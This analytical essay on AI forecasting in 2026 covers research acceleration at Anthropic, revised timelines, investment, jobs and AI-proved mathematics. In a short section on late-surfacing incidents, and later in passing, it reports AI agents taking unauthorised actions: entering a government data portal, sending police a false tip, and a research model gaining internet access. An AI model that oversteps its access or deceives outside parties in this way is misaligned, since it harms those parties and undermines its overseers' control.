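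Official documents can also give outsiders less information than insiders have. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR, the group that measures time horizons, later calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.2.

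METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes, as Anthropic did, that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. It also concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders read the review almost four months after that date.

Outsiders can sometimes work out some of the missing information from a single published number. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

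### Incidents that come to light late

Safety incidents also reach the public late. During 2026, AI agents from several companies took unauthorised actions on outside systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June. In one June case, an agent got into an Australian government data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) describes a July case involving a police website.

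| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters a government portal | June | September |
| Anthropic model sends police false information | July | By 9 October |
| Anthropic finishes training "Model 2" | July | 5 November |
| Anthropic finishes training "Model 4" | September–October | 5 November |

Some of these delays occurred because companies hadn't yet noticed the incidents. Whatever the cause of the delay, the most recent months always look quieter than they were. If incidents take three months to surface and their number doubles every six months, the latest monthly count available to outsiders is about 30% below the current one. A forecasting question on whether an incident will happen by 30 June may also resolve as "no" in July, only for an incident from before the deadline to come to light in September.

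### METR's study at Anthropic

The best outside look at an AI company's internal progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, headcounts and surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline requests for information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

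Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is spread, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

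METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's staff felt a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Todd had already doubted the size of an earlier figure of this kind in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, citing a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the pace could still have only doubled, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may have to wait weeks for computers to run it.

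The study's estimate could be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani report two of METR's reasons why it may be too high in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program can grade, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than the figures suggest. METR also lists signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, which could mean the estimate is too low.

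Readers can't judge these possibilities for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

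Mother Jones collected other objections. Critics doubt that METR can hold a company accountable while needing its cooperation, and one of the study's co-authors was offered a job by Anthropic during the project and turned it down. Data that OpenAI published later in November does more to weaken the finding itself. It was more detailed and showed only a small increase in the rate of progress of OpenAI's models on a similar measure. Anthropic may have pulled ahead, but METR's figure of 1.4 with all developers included also suggests that "twice as fast" does not describe the whole industry.

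### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a milestone they call the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it when AIs doing research without humans would serve it better than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the group's earliest forecast, a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

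METR's study was the largest single reason. From METR's figures, the group estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which accounts for roughly 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model, so the surprisal was at least 4.6 bits.

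The group then tried several ways of projecting the milestone.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

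These methods all rely heavily on evidence from one company, so they share any errors in it.

The last method also treats METR's estimate as if it were exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and an evaluator would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if the true speed-up were smaller. After such a report, the forecaster should raise the probability from 4% to 25%. That is a large change, but a smaller speed-up is still more likely. The group's best defence is that a result so unlikely under its model is also a reason to distrust the model. It has begun looking for the fault, but its preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion.

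Some people alarmed by the trend did not accept the new dates. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them were only catching up, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a speed-up for months. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said METR's report was "missing too much" to support such conclusions. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google falls far short of what such forecasts imply.

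The critics are right that the public evidence is too weak to make 2027 the expected date. But it is strong enough to make 2027 more than a negligible possibility, because a forecaster who dismissed METR's estimate entirely would have to explain why most of the team that saw the hidden evidence moved towards it.

### A small model of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasters who agree about the current pace of AI progress can still make predictions that differ by decades. AI that is better at research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress into months. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, which would weaken the effect.

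Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, and the better AI then makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much research, it will take 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 times as long as the first, or 9.6 months. If it needs 1.65 times as much, it will take 1.1 times as long, or 13.2 months.

Call this ratio *r* and suppose it stays the same from one doubling to the next. The time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is:

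12 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.8, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time approaches 12/0.2 = 60 months but never exceeds it. The doublings get closer together as month 60 approaches, and in the formula capability becomes infinite. When *r* is 1.1, four doublings take 56 months and the fifth finishes in month 73.

| *r* | Doublings in three years | Growth in five years | Time for ten doublings |
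|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.1 | Unlimited | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 96-fold | 6.5 years |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 32-fold | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 2.8 | 19-fold | 16 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 14-fold | 26 years |

If a milestone is ten doublings away in December 2026 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the date it arrives depends mostly on whether later doublings get faster or slower. It arrives in 2031 if each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, and in 2052 if each takes 1.2 times as long. That 21-year gap is about as wide as the disagreement among published forecasts. The other inputs matter much less. If every doubling takes the same time, needing 12 doublings instead of ten delays the milestone by two years, and starting with a ten-month doubling brings it forward by 20 months.

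The ratio is hard to estimate from early results. The second doubling takes 3.6 months longer at 1.1 than at 0.8, and nobody measures AI capability precisely enough to detect that difference reliably. Past acceleration isn't enough to determine the ratio either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared steady trends with hyperbolic ones, which grow without limit as they approach a fixed date, as the first series does. Three of four measures had accelerated by April 2026, but Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, and a new type of model can speed up progress once without starting a loop.

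The first series can't continue to month 60, because its twentieth doubling would take five days and developers need longer than that to train a large model and test whether it is better. They would also run short of electricity, suitable data and chips for experiments. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and cooling limits how fast chips can run. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the study.

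Such limits prevent infinite growth, but the outcome could still be out of the ordinary. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first series still has 11 doublings in five years, an increase of about 2,000-fold. The ratio could also rise above 1 long before then, as researchers use up the easier improvements.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

People can also slow the loop, and a forecast may persuade them to. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He had described the opposite case in 1936. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and his prediction helped to inspire the labour movement, which made them better off.

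Forecasts of fast AI progress could speed that progress up or slow it down. They attract investors and researchers, and a company that expects its rivals to speed up has a reason to do the same. McCandlish argues for the redactions on similar grounds, that publishing the evidence for a speed-up would help the speed-up spread.

In the autumn of 2026, warnings also led to proposals to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. At the end of the month, the leading companies signed a White House accord that cleared them to agree on safety standards together, though thezvi, in *AI #188*, describes it as only "morally binding". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

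In August, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in part of its training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The second pause was a response to an incident, so it is poor evidence that forecasts change behaviour. A single 11-day pause also delays everything after it by only 11 days.

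A wait that applied to every new generation would have a much larger effect. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law under which a much stronger model could not help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose each doubling in the first series needs one new generation, and the wait adds three months to each doubling. Five doublings would then fit into five years, the same number as with no feedback. The effect would be smaller if companies made progress by other means during the wait.

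Any such law also needs a way to measure whether a model is much stronger. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. None of these proposals is binding yet, and Anthropic is still warning investors of faster progress. In its amended share prospectus, quoted by thezvi in *AI #193*, the company says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

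A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast has to decide which probability to publish. Suppose a serious accident has a 70% chance if nobody expects it, and every ten points in the published forecast prompt precautions that cut the chance by five points. Publishing 70% reduces the real chance to 35%, so the forecast is far too high. Only a forecast of about 47% stays correct after publication, because 70 − 0.5 × 47 is about 47.

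That figure would score well, but it omits how bad things would be if a government did nothing, which is what the government most needs to know. Forecasters would do better to publish separate probabilities for the accident with and without precautions, along with the chance that people take those precautions. The AI Futures Project does part of this by making its 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial slowdown.

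If a slowdown happens, nobody can test a forecast that assumed there wouldn't be one, and a forecaster who was simply wrong can say that the warning worked. Forecasters can limit this problem by stating beforehand how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast. They can also predict what will happen before any slowdown takes effect, such as the pace of progress that an outside evaluator will find in the next six months.

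## How the AI industry could depart from expectations

Even if AI that outperforms the best human researchers arrives in 2027, we still won't know how much money AI companies will make or how many people will lose their jobs. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks people in the industry were clearly right that AI would get much better very fast. But they also predicted that it would transform the world, and he asks where the growth, the job losses and the changes to daily life are.

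Hanania sees AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, AI may matter as much as electricity did, but it will take decades to spread because companies, laws and habits change slowly. A critic quoted in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* replies that several measures of AI ability are growing exponentially, and that extrapolating these trends suggests very short timelines.

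### Revenue and investment

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

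Forecasts of revenue in 2030 are rarer and more extreme. One extrapolation puts Anthropic's revenue alone at $2 trillion that year. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the weight a baby would reach if it kept growing at the rate of its first months.

Anthropic's revenue would have to slightly more than double each year, which is slower than the 4.8-fold growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. The total is harder to believe than the growth rate. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX together took in $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Anthropic alone would need more than three-quarters as much. Customers would probably have to pay for it with money they now spend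 on wages. Revenue could fall short if cheap Chinese open-weight models push prices down.

Investment has also beaten expectations. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning capital spending of about $640 billion for the year. By October they were planning $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), and their third-quarter spending was up 84% on a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

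Their spending by 2030 is much less clear. The expert panel's $260 billion forecast for that year uses a narrower measure that probably excludes most data-centre spending. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

The case for a crash starts with the cost of this equipment. If it lasts six years on average, each year of spending $730 billion adds about $120 billion to annual costs, before electricity, staff and interest. Three years of spending at that rate add $365 billion. Some of the capacity serves ordinary cloud customers, but the spending still makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing fast for several more years.

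The companies are also running out of spare cash. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Borrowing has filled much of the gap. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. It also reports that the extra interest lenders demand over safe bonds has risen over three months.

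| Borrower | Median rise in extra interest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power | 5.57 |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing* reports that the company's notes due in 2031, issued only in April, traded near 72 cents on the dollar in late November.

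One argument against a crash is that customers are using what AI companies build. An analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) sees this as the main difference from the dot-com boom. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies. It found that 73% expected to raise their AI budgets and none planned to cut them, but they answered between May and July, before the autumn sell-off. Some demand also depends on help from suppliers. For example, Broadcom has guaranteed Anthropic's leases of Broadcom chips.

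Share prices are a poor guide to how the AI industry will develop. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026) cites an estimate that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $2.75 trillion in market value by 20 November, even though its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. Part of that fall may have been due to the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned two days later.

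Lenders have so far raised borrowing costs for weaker borrowers but barely for the largest ones, so the bond market does not yet point to a general crash. An early sign of one would be a large company cutting its spending plans for lack of money or demand. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a cut within six months. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

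### From benchmarks to real work

The expert panel's median forecasts are that by 2030 people will use generative AI in 18% of work hours, and AI will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. How much this would raise output is uncertain, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

The best-known evidence is METR's early-2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it added 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

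The result was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. It also came from people using the tools of the time on large, mature projects they knew well, so it is weak evidence about beginners or later models.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

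Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The gain is large for two models released in the same year, but it comes from a single task with a clear measure of success.

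Companies can program faster without finishing more. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, their staff produced 30% more lines of code but completed planned tasks and features at about the same rate. New code took 49% longer to get through review, and more employees had to check it.

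In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared projections from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The projection in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October.

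Some of the gap was predictable. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program can grade every task and that few tasks penalize mistakes. METR (2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. The benchmark figures are also imprecise. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50% success had an interval of five to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

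OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates success rates for research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. The data also supports a more optimistic reading.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on long tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At these success rates, the length of task AI could handle had more than doubled in seven months. That is faster than the first trend METR found on its benchmark, unless researchers had started giving agents easier work. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

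Naam is right that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do reliably on real work. The claim that AI is improving much more slowly on real work is weaker, because it depends on the success rate chosen.

A high success rate matters because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours. When an agent tries it first, the person spends an hour checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. The table shows the average time the person needs, including when checking takes only 15 minutes.

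| Agent's success rate | One hour to check | 15 minutes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 46% | 2.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 0.4 hours |

If checking an agent's work takes an hour, an agent that succeeds less than a third of the time slows the person down. One that succeeds 46% of the time cuts the time needed by only 13%. AI can therefore improve for years with little effect on output, then have a large effect once it becomes reliable and easy to check. An early sign of that larger effect would be companies like those in the Harvard study finishing more tasks as well as writing more code.

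### Jobs and growth

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 without changing the economy much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The table adds the economists' forecasts of labour-force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), as reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

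| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of one-day freelance software jobs | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Nearly all five-day freelance software jobs | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people | 14% | 55.0% |

Labour force participation was 62.6% in 2025, and ageing would lower it even without AI. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. In the scenario with rapid AI progress, the economists expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that one extra percentage point of annual growth would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be.

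The economists surveyed disagreed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. Knowing how good AI will be in 2030 would therefore remove only about a twentieth of the uncertainty. The survey closed before most of the rapid progress of 2026, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario a higher probability than the 14% they gave it then. That change alone would barely narrow their forecasts of growth.

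Economists who expected modest effects pointed out that companies took decades to benefit fully from electricity and personal computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants. Those who expected faster growth mostly counted on scientific breakthroughs.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity are just as far apart. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found in experiments that each year of progress in AI models cut the time for professional tasks by 8%. It projects a productivity gain of 20% over a decade, or about 1.8% a year. That projection assumes savings on individual tasks carry over to the whole economy,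 which the Harvard study gives reason to doubt.

The current figures fit the economists' caution better than predictions of upheaval. American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its recent range, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, but Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of this to the AI construction boom. Growth from building data centres doesn't show that AI is making other companies more productive.

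The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Radiology shows the risk of predicting employment directly from what AI can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand. In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis but hadn't made that clear, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients, and many other jobs likewise include tasks beyond the one AI might take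 over. Hinton's claim that he was right about the direction is harder to test because he gave no new date.

### Power, chips and local opposition

The expert panel's median forecast is that AI will use 7% of American electricity by 2030. Power already limits the building of data centres. Investing News Network reports that power shortages and higher interest rates made new ones slower and more expensive to build in 2026. Edged Compute delayed opening a site in Chicago until 2028 because its power connection was late, and S&P Global Ratings downgraded its bonds. Oracle alone plans to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years, about as much power as five million American homes use.

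Local opposition could slow building further. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The S&P 500 share index then fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), though investors were already worried about spending.

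A company that loses a local vote can usually build somewhere else, so even 40 defeats might reduce national capacity very little. State or federal limits would matter much more. The National's *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally* (2026) notes that many of the Democrats who will help control Congress from January promised voters they would push back against data centres. A serious bill to restrict data centres nationally, or more delays like the one in Chicago, would be an early sign that capacity will fall short.

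Chips are a separate limit, because factories take years to build. Supply has grown quickly so far, judging by Nvidia's revenue, which doubled in a year, though some of that increase may reflect higher prices. Efficiency gains could produce a surprise in the other direction by letting companies do more with the power and chips they have. When Google published TurboQuant, a method for running AI models with much less memory, shares in memory-chip makers fell. But lower costs might also lead customers to use more AI.

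### A financing collapse while AI keeps improving

Many people would take a crash in AI investment as proof that the technology had failed. But investors can lose their money while AI keeps getting better. A collapse of that kind would need several steps:

1. Lenders refuse the weaker data-centre companies loans they can afford. This has partly happened, but CoreWeave still expects to borrow at 7% to 7.5% if it offers Nvidia chips as security.
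2. Those companies cancel orders, and the chipmakers that helped finance their customers take losses.
3. The largest cloud companies cut their spending too. They can't do this quickly, because Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.
4. AI companies that depend on investors can't raise enough money to keep expanding.

Existing data centres would still work, and if their owners went bankrupt, buyers could get them cheaply and rent them out for less. Researchers would also keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 3.6-fold a year and that better methods triple what each unit of it can do, for a combined gain of almost 11-fold a year. If computing power stopped growing, better methods alone would still give a threefold gain each year. Measured in doublings, progress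 would continue at a little under half its previous pace.

The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. It could be smaller if AI took over more of the research. Either way, a forecaster who treated the crash as evidence that AI had stalled would underestimate progress over the next few years. Benchmark scores and success rates on real tasks would track that progress better than share prices.

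### A sudden fall in demand for office labour

A sharp fall in office employment would surprise most economists. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected unemployment of only about 6%, while Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push it to 10–20% within five years. The economists' 80% interval for labor force participation in 2030 under the rapid scenario starts at 54.7%, which leaves about a 10% chance of a lower rate. They gave that scenario a 14% chance, so if participation is very unlikely to fall that far in the other scenarios, the overall probability is about 1.4%, equivalent to about six bits of surprise.

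Such a fall would also need several steps:

1. AI becomes reliable at whole jobs, including the parts that nobody writes down. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.
2. Checking becomes quick. In the Harvard study, the opposite happened.
3. Customers don't want enough extra work to keep everyone busy. If a three-hour task takes 1.2 hours, demand has to grow 2.5-fold to keep the same number of people employed.
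4. Many employers cut staff at about the same time, perhaps in a recession, and the people who lose their jobs can't quickly find others.

People who see AI as a normal technology can argue that adoption will be slow because companies have to reorganise, managers have to trust the results, and someone has to take responsibility for mistakes. Those are good reasons to think office employment won't fall soon, but they don't show that the fall would be gradual. Once a few companies had worked out how to run an office with far fewer people, their competitors could copy them much faster, especially if they could buy the whole system from one supplier.

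The first sign would probably appear in hiring, since companies can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss staff. The fall in jobs for young Americans could be an early case. The evidence would be much stronger if the fall were larger at companies that use AI heavily. The Danish researchers looked for that kind of link and didn't find it.

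## How AI in science could depart from expectations

Mathematics has few of the obstacles that slow companies' use of AI, and AI has beaten expert forecasts there by decades. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, AI researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

The question was about an AI that is given a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues use this wording for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from year to year. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could, if it chose, get AI to do it in under a year. On a literal reading of that definition, a solution in September 2026 means the task was already feasible in September 2025, nine months after the survey.

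According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. In the 2023 survey, each respondent judged only four of the 39 tasks. If the 2024 survey worked the same way, about 160 people answered this question. The date is when the average of their probability curves reaches 50%, so it may differ from the median respondent's own date.

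In the 2023 survey, the estimate was 27 years, or about 2050. The researchers' date therefore moved about four years later, even though AI had reached silver-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in the meantime. That shift may be noise, because there were so few answers per task.

### Four months of results

Most of the results below come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

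| Date in 2026 | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Lean |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems | Lean code for about 45% of papers |
| 26 October | Existence half of the Yang–Mills problem | Computer check and five outside experts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| 4 December | Exotic four-dimensional spheres | Lean, for the main result |

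The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

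People helped more than the survey's wording allows. OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on a related problem, and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The proof also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI, although their version still needed a force that wasn't smooth.

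OpenAI's October release fits the wording better. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. In *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, counted the papers with Lean code.

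Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). The other half of the Millennium Prize problem, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

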